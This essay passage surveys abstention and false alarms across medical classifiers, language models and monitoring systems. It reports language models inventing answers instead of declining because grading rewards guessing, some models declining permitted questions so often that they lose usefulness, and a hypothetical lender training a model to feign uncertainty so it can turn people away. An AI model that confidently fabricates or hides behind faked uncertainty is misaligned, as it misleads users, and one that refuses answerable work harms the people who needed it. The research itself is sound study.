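Hendrickx and colleagues treat ambiguous and unfamiliar cases as separate reasons to abstain. A case can be ambiguous because ill and healthy patients produce similar images, or because the chosen type of model cannot represent the boundary between the two groups. More training data of the same kind does not fix either problem. A case can be unfamiliar because the training set was incomplete, a sensor broke, patients changed over time or someone designed the input to mislead the classifier.

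Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, but if a knee X-ray gets a score of 0.99 for pneumonia, the rule accepts the label for any d above 0.01. Unfamiliar inputs therefore need a separate check.

The two kinds of abstention also tend to need different designs. A filter in front of the classifier can compare each input with the training data and reject unfamiliar ones. It works with any classifier but can't measure how uncertain the classifier is, so Hendrickx and colleagues note that engineers typically use it only for unfamiliar inputs. A rule applied to the classifier's output can catch ambiguous cases. Engineers can also train a single model to both label and abstain, which may improve both but makes it harder to find out why the model rejected a case. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* (2024) proposes a single framework for ordinary, shifted and unfamiliar inputs, since a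 classifier in use will encounter all three.

Knowing why the classifier declined helps whoever receives the case. A radiologist who looks at an ambiguous chest X-ray may be no surer than the classifier, and the patient may need a blood test or a CT scan. If the image shows a knee, the radiologist only has to notice that somebody sent the wrong image. When the screen shows "no result" for both, the staff have to work out which problem they have.

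### Abstention across groups of patients

A better average can hide a worse result for some patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five collections of images and text. One contained 156,848 chest X-rays, which a network checked for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

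Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst-performing group did not always rise. As the network abstained more, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell on the X-rays, and it fell steadily on photographs of celebrities classified by hair colour. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

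Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score with a plus sign if the label is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose the margins of one group follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation above zero. The classifier is right on 84% of this group, and its accuracy rises to 96% if it abstains whenever the margin is within one standard deviation of zero. If a second group's curve is centred a quarter of a standard deviation below zero, accuracy starts at 40% and the same threshold lowers it to 32%, because more of the confident labels are wrong than right. The classifier also answers fewer cases in the second group, 33% compared with 52%.

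One remedy is to train the network to do about equally well on each group before it abstains at all. When Jones and colleagues did this, abstention improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, but a hospital may not have recorded the group or thought of it. Admission forms, for example, have no category for patients with fluid but no tube.

Rabanser's more recent thesis shows that institutions could also misuse abstention deliberately. A lender, for example, could train a model to report low confidence for people it would rather not serve, while keeping the model's accuracy high, and then turn them away and blame uncertainty. The proposed defence is to look for people on whom the model is right much more often than its confidence implies, and to use cryptography to prove that the audited model is the one in use. This can work only if the audit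 data include the people affected.

A classifier may also have to decline many cases if designers use abstention to make up for lost accuracy. Differential privacy protects patients by adding noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the network, but this reduces accuracy. Rabanser measured how many cases a private model had to decline to match the accuracy of an ordinary one. With weak or moderate privacy, declining 20–30% was often enough, but on CIFAR-10 the model had to decline more than 70% at every privacy level tested. If a hospital's classifier declined this often, people would still need to read more than 70% of its X-rays.

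### Ungradable photographs in Thai clinics

When a classifier declines a case, someone has to deal with it, which was often difficult in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, who need regular checks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used a Google system to read photographs of patients' eyes. The system rejected many photographs as ungradable. Beede and colleagues attribute problems with its performance and the nurses' work partly to conditions in the clinics that a test on an existing set of images would not reveal.

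An ungradable photograph need not be ambiguous in Chow's sense or show anything unfamiliar. The eye may be easy to diagnose from a sharper picture. A strict quality check makes the system's accuracy on the remaining photographs look better, but the clinic has to retake each rejected photograph or refer the patient.

A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. In total, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, swelling of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Because that figure combines disease with abstention, it does not show how many referrals were due to ungradable images alone. Specialists also reviewed every image as a safeguard, so the study could not measure how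 much work the system would save without them. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, suggests that one possible advantage of the system is more objective decisions about which images are ungradable, since human graders have to make that judgement too.

In Chow's rule, d should include all these burdens. If a specialist can look at a rejected photograph within minutes, d might be 0.02, and the system should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. If the patient would have to travel for a day and might not go, d might be 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 80%. The same network should therefore abstain less often in a remote clinic than in a city hospital, even though its errors may be harder to catch in the clinic.

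## How a text generator declines, and why it often answers instead

The X-ray classifier's reject option is a threshold outside the network, and most text generators have no equivalent. "I don't know" is made of ordinary tokens, and a generator writes it only when training or instructions have made those tokens more likely than the start of an answer. A hospital can make its classifier more cautious by changing one number, but to make its discharge program more cautious, it has to rewrite the instructions, retrain the model or build a separate gate around it.

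### Declining in part

Suppose the woman's notes record that she received an antibiotic but not which one. The discharge program could refuse to write the summary, which would help nobody. It could also write "an antibiotic" or "probably amoxicillin", leave the treatment out, or ask the ward doctor for the name. Kalai and colleagues count hedging, omitting details and asking questions as ways to signal uncertainty, but their analysis of grading covers only the choice between an answer and "I don't know".

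Partial abstention is hard to score. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, counts any response that avoids a definitive answer as an abstention, including one that adds caveats or covers only part of the question. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

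Other benchmarks discourage partial answers. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a short description of a person or thing that included three named facts. A model earned one point for each correct fact, or one point in total if it declined the whole question. An omitted fact scored zero, the same as a false one, so a model that doubted one of the three facts lost nothing by guessing it.

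### Token probabilities

A gate needs a score, and the cheapest one comes from the generator's own token probabilities. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, average their logarithms over an answer of m tokens:

s = (1/m) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

On short factual questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86 in six small open models.

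The score is less informative for whole sentences, because a token can be improbable either when the fact is doubtful or when the sentence could have been phrased another way. Suppose the discharge program writes a ten-token sentence in which the drug's name has a probability of 0.2 and the other nine tokens have 0.99. The average log-probability is −0.17, equivalent to 0.84 per token. In another ten-token sentence, the drug's name and six other tokens have 0.99, but three tokens of ordinary phrasing have 0.5 each because other phrasings would have done as well. This second sentence scores lower, at 0.81 per token, even though its drug name is more reliable.

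### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to tell whether a model is guessing is to ask it the same question several times. A model that has learned a fact should keep giving it, while a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Comparing the answers word for word would again confuse differences in phrasing with differences in fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by measuring how much the answers disagree in meaning.

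*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the steps. The program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose ten answers about the woman's antibiotic all name amoxicillin, but four read "amoxicillin", three "she took amoxicillin" and three "it was amoxicillin". The entropy over wordings is 1.09, but the entropy over meanings is 0 because all ten answers belong to one group. For another patient, five answers read "amoxicillin" and five "doxycycline", and both entropies are 0.69. Entropy over wordings is therefore higher for the first patient, even though all her answers agree, while semantic entropy is correctly higher for the second.

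The method detected errors better than token-level confidence, on both short questions and longer texts. It requires several runs per question, and the runs need some randomness. The Dutch hospital's program always selected the most likely token, so with that setting it would write the same summary every time and the entropy would always be zero.

### A gate that conflicting sources could pass

Semantic entropy cannot flag an error that a model repeats every time. A small experiment by Hintsanen shows how such errors get past a gate that relies on agreement. The gate asks a question three times and records the share of answers that agree (A). It rephrases the question and measures how much the new answer overlaps with the old one (P). It also measures what share of the answer's content words appear in the text supplied with the question (C). It blocks the answer if

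S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

is above 0.55. Hintsanen tried this with three older OpenAI models on 50 questions of five kinds. For ten of the questions, the supplied text contained two sources that contradicted each other, so the model should have declined. The gate let an answer through on seven of those ten, both for GPT-4o-mini and for GPT-4o.

In these cases the model had picked one source and kept to it. At least two of its three answers agreed (A was 0.67 or more), rephrasing changed them only moderately (P was 0.46 or more), and some of their words came from the chosen source (C was 0.26 or more). S was therefore at most 1 − 1.39/3, or 0.54, just below the threshold.

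Ten questions per model is a tiny sample, and a slightly stricter threshold could have changed the count. But a stricter threshold cannot solve the underlying problem. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so a model that always repeats one source's claim gets the same scores whether or not the claim is correct. The answers had some support, since one of the sources stated them, but the model was at fault for not indicating that the sources conflicted.

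A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better on these questions, and both models declined all ten. But each model also declined one of the ten questions that the text did answer, whereas the gate blocked none of those answers. On 100 questions with no accompanying text, the weakest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, followed the instruction only 62 times, while the gate blocked all 100 of its answers. The gate succeeded partly because C is zero when there is no text, so an answer can pass only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. Hintsanen's combination of gate and instruction takes about 22 calls to the model per question, which would be a lot for a chatbot with many users.

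### Familiar names and the default refusal

Some signals of doubt are present inside the model before it writes anything. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of the internal features of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature is a pattern of activity that appears when the network detects a particular thing. According to a summary in the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model tends to refuse by default, but features that respond to known names suppress this tendency. The model therefore answers when given a famous name and says that it can't answer when given an unknown one.

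This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact requested. Anthropic's researchers suggested that many hallucinations begin this way. Another group found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Adjusting them made the model refuse questions about people it had information on, or invent details about people it had none on. The group had found the features in the base model, but adjusting them also affected the chat version, so later training had apparently connected refusal to a signal that was already there. The Polish Bielik models may lack that connection, since they distinguished famous from invented names very well but almost never refused.

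Refusals are easier to predict than errors. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) tried to predict both in eleven small models. For each question, they calculated how the model's internal weights would have to change to make it begin with "Sure" or with "Unfortunately", and trained a small classifier on the pattern of changes. The classifier predicted whether the model would decline with 94–99% accuracy, but its accuracy in predicting whether an answer would be right was only 71–78%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap is unsurprising because a refusal depends only on the model, while the correctness of an answer also depends on the world. It means that a model's inclination to answer is a poor guide to whether it should answer.

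### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

A model can have a usable signal of doubt and still answer. Kalai and colleagues trace this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. A model that guesses 365 strangers' birthdays will, on average, score one point and make 364 false statements, while a model that declines every time will score zero.

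"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead to a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair reply that contains invented facts. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

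OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the grading rule matters. Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. If each wrong answer loses a point, the newer model scores much higher. The exam rule sets this penalty for a confidence level of 50%.

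The argument shows what a test rewards, but a leaderboard affects a model only through its developers, who can choose to reward something else in training. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Their example also suggests that the pressure can be modest, since the more cautious model was only two percentage points less accurate, although the two models differ in more than caution.

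The argument also assumes that some answer would be marked correct. If a problem leaves out a number needed to solve it, no figure is correct and guessing can't raise the score. Right-or-wrong grading can then explain an invented figure only if the model learned to guess on problems that have solutions and does the same on those that don't.

### AbstentionBench and training for reasoning

AbstentionBench provides some evidence that the habit carries over. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models on them. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary detail. One asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything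 before the final question in maths and science problems.

Models declined nearly all the questions in a set of well-known mysteries but almost none in MediQ, a medical set. Model size made little difference, as the versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declined about equally often on average.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. The drop appeared even in maths and science, the fields that reasoning training concentrates on. When the researchers gave s1, one of the two, more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The 24% figure comes from only two models,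 so it may not hold for reasoning training in general, though the drop appeared on every dataset.

The most direct evidence for the incentive argument comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training the models to imitate good answers and then to learn from people's preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, and it reduced abstention. This reward gives no credit for "I don't know", so the reduction is what we would expect if the incentive argument is right.

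### Doubts that appear only in the working

Kirichenko and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using maths problems that were missing information or made no sense. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The smallest Llama-based model did so for 16.9% of the unanswerable problems, and Qwen3-14B for 54.2%. When a model failed to do so, it either invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99, or kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

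The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the models' reasoning, most of these classifiers could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers interrupted reasoning that was going in circles and demanded an answer, the model said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases. That figure is generous because each interruption gave the model another chance, but the models could often also explain correctly what was wrong with the problem. Monitoring the internal signal and prompting the model to stop raised abstention to 60.9% for the Llama-based model and 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by one or two percentage points.

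Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, report that very little training can make a model decline more unanswerable questions. They trained on a single problem, which asked for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gave the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth. Adding a two-sentence instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions raised Qwen3-4B's abstention on such questions from 47.0% to 74.8%. Li and Gu then trained the model, without the instruction, to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that had it. After ten updates on the payphone problem, the model declined 86.1% of unanswerable questions, including questions about history and graduate-level science.

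One problem could hardly have taught the model to spot missing information in all those subjects, so the training evidently made it act on an ability it already had. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the solvable version, the improvement disappeared. However, training on the unanswerable version lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on some other unanswerable problems had almost no effect, and a smaller version of the model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved only from 53.5% to 64.1%.

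### Abstention in newer models

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later tests have also found that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The gap between performance on answerable and unanswerable questions was wider for the reasoning versions, which reasoned at length when they should have declined. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction to test models that plan a robot's actions. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort reduced abstention, and model size had little effect.

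A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily better at abstaining. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". Every question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. The table shows how often each model abstained.

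| Model | Right answer offered | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra. The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how much removing the answer changed that rate.

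Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was among the options, which seems harsh on a model that could not tell which option was right. Astra's caution did improve its accuracy on the questions it answered. Their figures imply that when the right answer was available, Astra got about 92% of those questions right, compared with 58% for Sol, which answered nearly every question. But when the right answer was missing, Astra often chose a wrong option instead of abstaining, and its wrong answers rose from about 3% of all questions to 26%. Language models wrote and checked these questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the "right" answers may be mistaken.

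Scoreboards have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that adds points for right answers, deducts points for wrong ones and gives zero for declining. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks to Harder Business Tests*, the company added it to its main index in the same revision that removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

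Scores have since risen a long way, but a model that is mostly right may still rarely decline. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of questions on one 2026 version of the board and had a net score of 43. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on 24% and declined only 9%, so it gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

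On the latest leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%, but two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest rate, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned some has to judge each question separately.

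### The cost of declining too often

Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models from 2025 and earlier on their questions about people and things. Declining clearly prevented errors in one pair of small models. Llama-3.1-8B declined far more often than Gemma-2-9B but gave just as many descriptions that fitted the subject, 38.8% of the time for each model. Llama declined about half of the remaining questions and gave an unfitting description for the others, which made up 30.0% of the total. Gemma almost never declined and gave an unfitting description for 58.7% of all questions.

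Other models declined so often that they were much less useful. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, while the full GPT-5 declined 10% and had the highest score. If the hospital's program declined half of its discharge summaries, doctors would have to write those by hand, including some that the program could have written correctly.

Whether GPT-5-mini's caution was worthwhile depends on the value of declining. The benchmark gives one point out of a possible three for declining, so a model scores better by declining when it expects to get fewer than one of the three facts right. After adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-5-mini scored 49.6% and GPT-4.1-mini, which declined only 0.4% of the questions, scored 48.1%. When the models answered, 7.7% of GPT-5-mini's descriptions and 21.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's did not fit the subject. People who check every answer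 anyway might prefer GPT-4.1-mini, while those who can't check might prefer GPT-5-mini. Robertson and colleagues would like models to tell users where to find reliable information when they decline, so that users lose less by not getting an answer.

### Training without labelled answers

Developers normally need a large set of questions with known answers to teach a model when to decline, because they train it to decline the questions it gets wrong. Asaria and colleagues tried to do without the known answers. They ranked the training questions by the model's average log-probability on its own answer, then trained the model to write "I'm not sure" for the lowest-ranked questions and to repeat its original answer, right or wrong, for the rest.

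They compared this with the usual method on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, adjusting the threshold so that both versions of each model answered roughly the same share of 700 test questions. They detected no difference between the two methods in any of the six models. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4% with the free signal and to 14.9% with labelled answers. Training the model harder on the doubtful questions, instead of having it decline them, did not reduce errors.

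After training, the models left most questions unanswered. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 38% of them, and Qwen3-4B reduced its error rate from 66.0% to 18.5% by answering only 9%. The same score could have been used as an external gate, like the classifier's threshold. Training it into the model removes the need for a separate scorer, but the developers have to choose the level of caution in advance, and a hospital that wants a different level has to train the model again.

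The method also can't correct errors that the model makes with high confidence. If a wrong answer scores too high for the method to flag, that answer becomes the training target, so the method trains the model to give it again. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items got such an answer. This figure must refer to a much looser threshold, because wrong answers made up less than a tenth of all items at the coverage in their main comparison.

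## False alarms in anomaly detectors

Unlike a text generator, which runs when someone asks it a question, an anomaly detector runs all the time, and usually there is nothing to find. A bedside monitor can therefore judge 90% of moments correctly and still produce mostly false alarms. Whether that makes it a bad monitor depends partly on how the nurse is supposed to interpret an alarm.

### Why rare events make most alarms false

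A detector scores its stream one short time window at a time. Its designers choose the threshold, how long a reading must stay abnormal to trigger an alarm, and whether a continuing problem triggers one alarm or many. Some heart monitors, for example, signal ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, after six abnormal beats in a row at 100 a minute or more.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 time windows, and 10 of them contain a real event. A sensitivity of 90% means it catches 9 of the 10 events, and a specificity of 90% means it sounds a false alarm in 99 of the other 990 windows. A nurse hears 108 alarms, of which 9, or about 8%, are real.

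The share of windows that contain an event, here 1%, is the base rate. The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only from 8% to 9%, because it would add one true alarm and remove no false ones. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10 and raise the PPV to nearly 50%. The adult X-ray tool was less accurate than this monitor, but half its marks on children's X-rays were correct because the base rate in that group was 15%.

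Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, at most about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were guesses.

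Real security teams face even worse odds. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. That percentage is not a PPV for attacks, because one attack can set off many alerts. A single database break-in in November 2021 produced about 1,100, nearly all for repeated login attempts from the captured server. Companies can also receive large numbers of alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 in one week from a single tool in one company's network, all triggered by six detection rules.

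### Checking 12,671 heart alarms

Researchers have to check alarms against other evidence to find out how many are false. Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every signal and alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day.

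Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of serious heart rhythms. They compared each alarm with seven ECG leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and when necessary with blood pressure, blood oxygen and the patient's record. They counted an alarm for asystole (a stopped heart) as false if any lead showed a heartbeat. Two people separately rated 300 alarms and agreed 95% of the time. The nurse scientists judged 88.8% of all the alarms false and were undecided on only 15. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm.

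One patient produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure is less representative of a typical bed than it seems. But even if every alarm from that patient was false, about 80% of the others were false too. More importantly, the researchers did not look for missed events when no alarm sounded, so their data don't give a sensitivity. The PPV was about 11% for these six alarm types, and the data don't include a false alarm rate for the other 2.5 million alarms.

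### Sepsis alerts and the choice of what to count

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a medical records company, that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on about 38,000 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the model issued alerts for nearly 7,000 patients, and only 12% of those alerts were right. It also missed 67% of the sepsis cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments the model correctly issued no alert in 95.3% of cases without sepsis, but only 7.6% of its alerts were right.

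Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | PPV per visit | PPV per score, next 4 hours |
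|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 2% |

MetroHealth had much higher specificity than Oregon but a lower positive predictive value per visit, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital that copies another's threshold can't expect the same share of its alerts to be false, even if the model works equally well at both.

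The last two columns describe the same model at the same thresholds. In the first, a visit counts as correctly flagged if an alert came at any time before sepsis began. In the second, every high score is counted separately and is correct only if sepsis begins within four hours. A patient who never develops sepsis may stay for days and add hundreds of uneventful scores, which lowers the base rate. A high score ten hours before sepsis begins is therefore wrong under the second measure but not the first, though a doctor might find the early warning useful.

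Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting per patient with counting per prediction on 31,951 stays at hospitals near Boston. The PPV was 14.5% per patient, or 6 false alerts for every true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that counting per patient makes the model look better than it does to doctors, who receive alerts one at a time. That is a good reason to publish both figures, but neither is the model's definitive false alarm rate, because whether a prediction counts as false depends on the deadline chosen for the predicted event.

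Developers and researchers can also define the event differently, so the same alert could be true by one definition and false by another. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes.

### True alarms that need no response

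Drew and colleagues judged 502 of 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms to be true. One patient, whose implanted device stopped each episode, accounted for 334 of them. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the threshold for action in treatment guidelines. The remaining 156 were non-actionable, but a perfectly accurate monitor would still have sounded them because they were true.

An alarm can become non-actionable without becoming less accurate. In the same month, the monitors recorded 854,901 alarms for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats. Coronary care units once had standing orders to treat frequent ones with drugs. Then a trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the extra beats, though the monitors continued to detect them.

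Security analysts have a similar category. Yang and colleagues call an alert a benign trigger if it correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that an organisation keeps because its old systems need it. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts at the supercomputing centre, and failed attacks at least another 27%. At most about a quarter were anything else, including harmless activity that the software mistook for an attack. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 20 security staff, who commonly said that most of their so-called false positives were benign triggers.

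Many quoted percentages combine false alarms with true alarms that need no response. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (Zeidabadinejad, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 85–99% for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant". *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives almost the same range, 86–99.5%, for false alarms alone. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts non-actionable alarms at over 80%, and *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) uses "non-actionable" for false and nuisance alarms together. The combined figure is useful for measuring workload, because a nurse loses the same few minutes to either kind of alarm, but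 it is a poor guide to what needs fixing. A better algorithm can remove false alarms, but removing true alarms that need no response means changing what the hospital sets the monitor to report.

Some of those alarms are also useful. All 12 of the long episodes were life-threatening, and at the tenth second nobody knows whether an episode will stop by itself. Drew and colleagues warn that 30 seconds is too long for a monitor to wait before sounding.

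### Invented events and the price of caution

A false asystole alarm indicates that a patient's heart has stopped when it is still beating. The designers wrote the alarm message, so the error is closer to a classifier's wrong label than to a confabulation. False numbers on the monitor's screen are closer to confabulation. In one recording, movement that was probably toothbrushing disturbed the signals, and the monitor showed a breathing rate of 162 a minute. But even that figure resembles a classifier's unfounded confidence score more than an invented medical history.

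A detector can raise false alarms even when it is set correctly. If a missed event is 99 times as bad as a needless check, then comparing expected losses, as in Chow's rule, means the detector should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an event is above 1%. About 99 in 100 alarms for windows just above that threshold will be false, so a low PPV doesn't prove that the detector is faulty.

Epic replied that the Michigan study used a low alert threshold, so more false positives were to be expected (*Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Healthcare Innovation). That can explain the false alerts but not the missed patients. A low threshold should catch more cases, yet the model still missed two thirds of them, and a higher threshold would have missed at least as many.

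If a detector could have caught the same events with fewer false alarms, the extra ones were unnecessary. When Wong and colleagues set both versions of Epic's model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV per visit was 7–14% for the old version and 13–26% for the new one, so many of the old version's false alerts were avoidable. The heart monitors also gave avoidable false alarms. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven leads, and Drew and colleagues argue that an algorithm that used all of them could have avoided these alarms. The patient who accounted for nearly half of all the checked alarms had weak signals in the limb leads but a strong enough one in the chest lead.

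### Alarms as statements and as handovers

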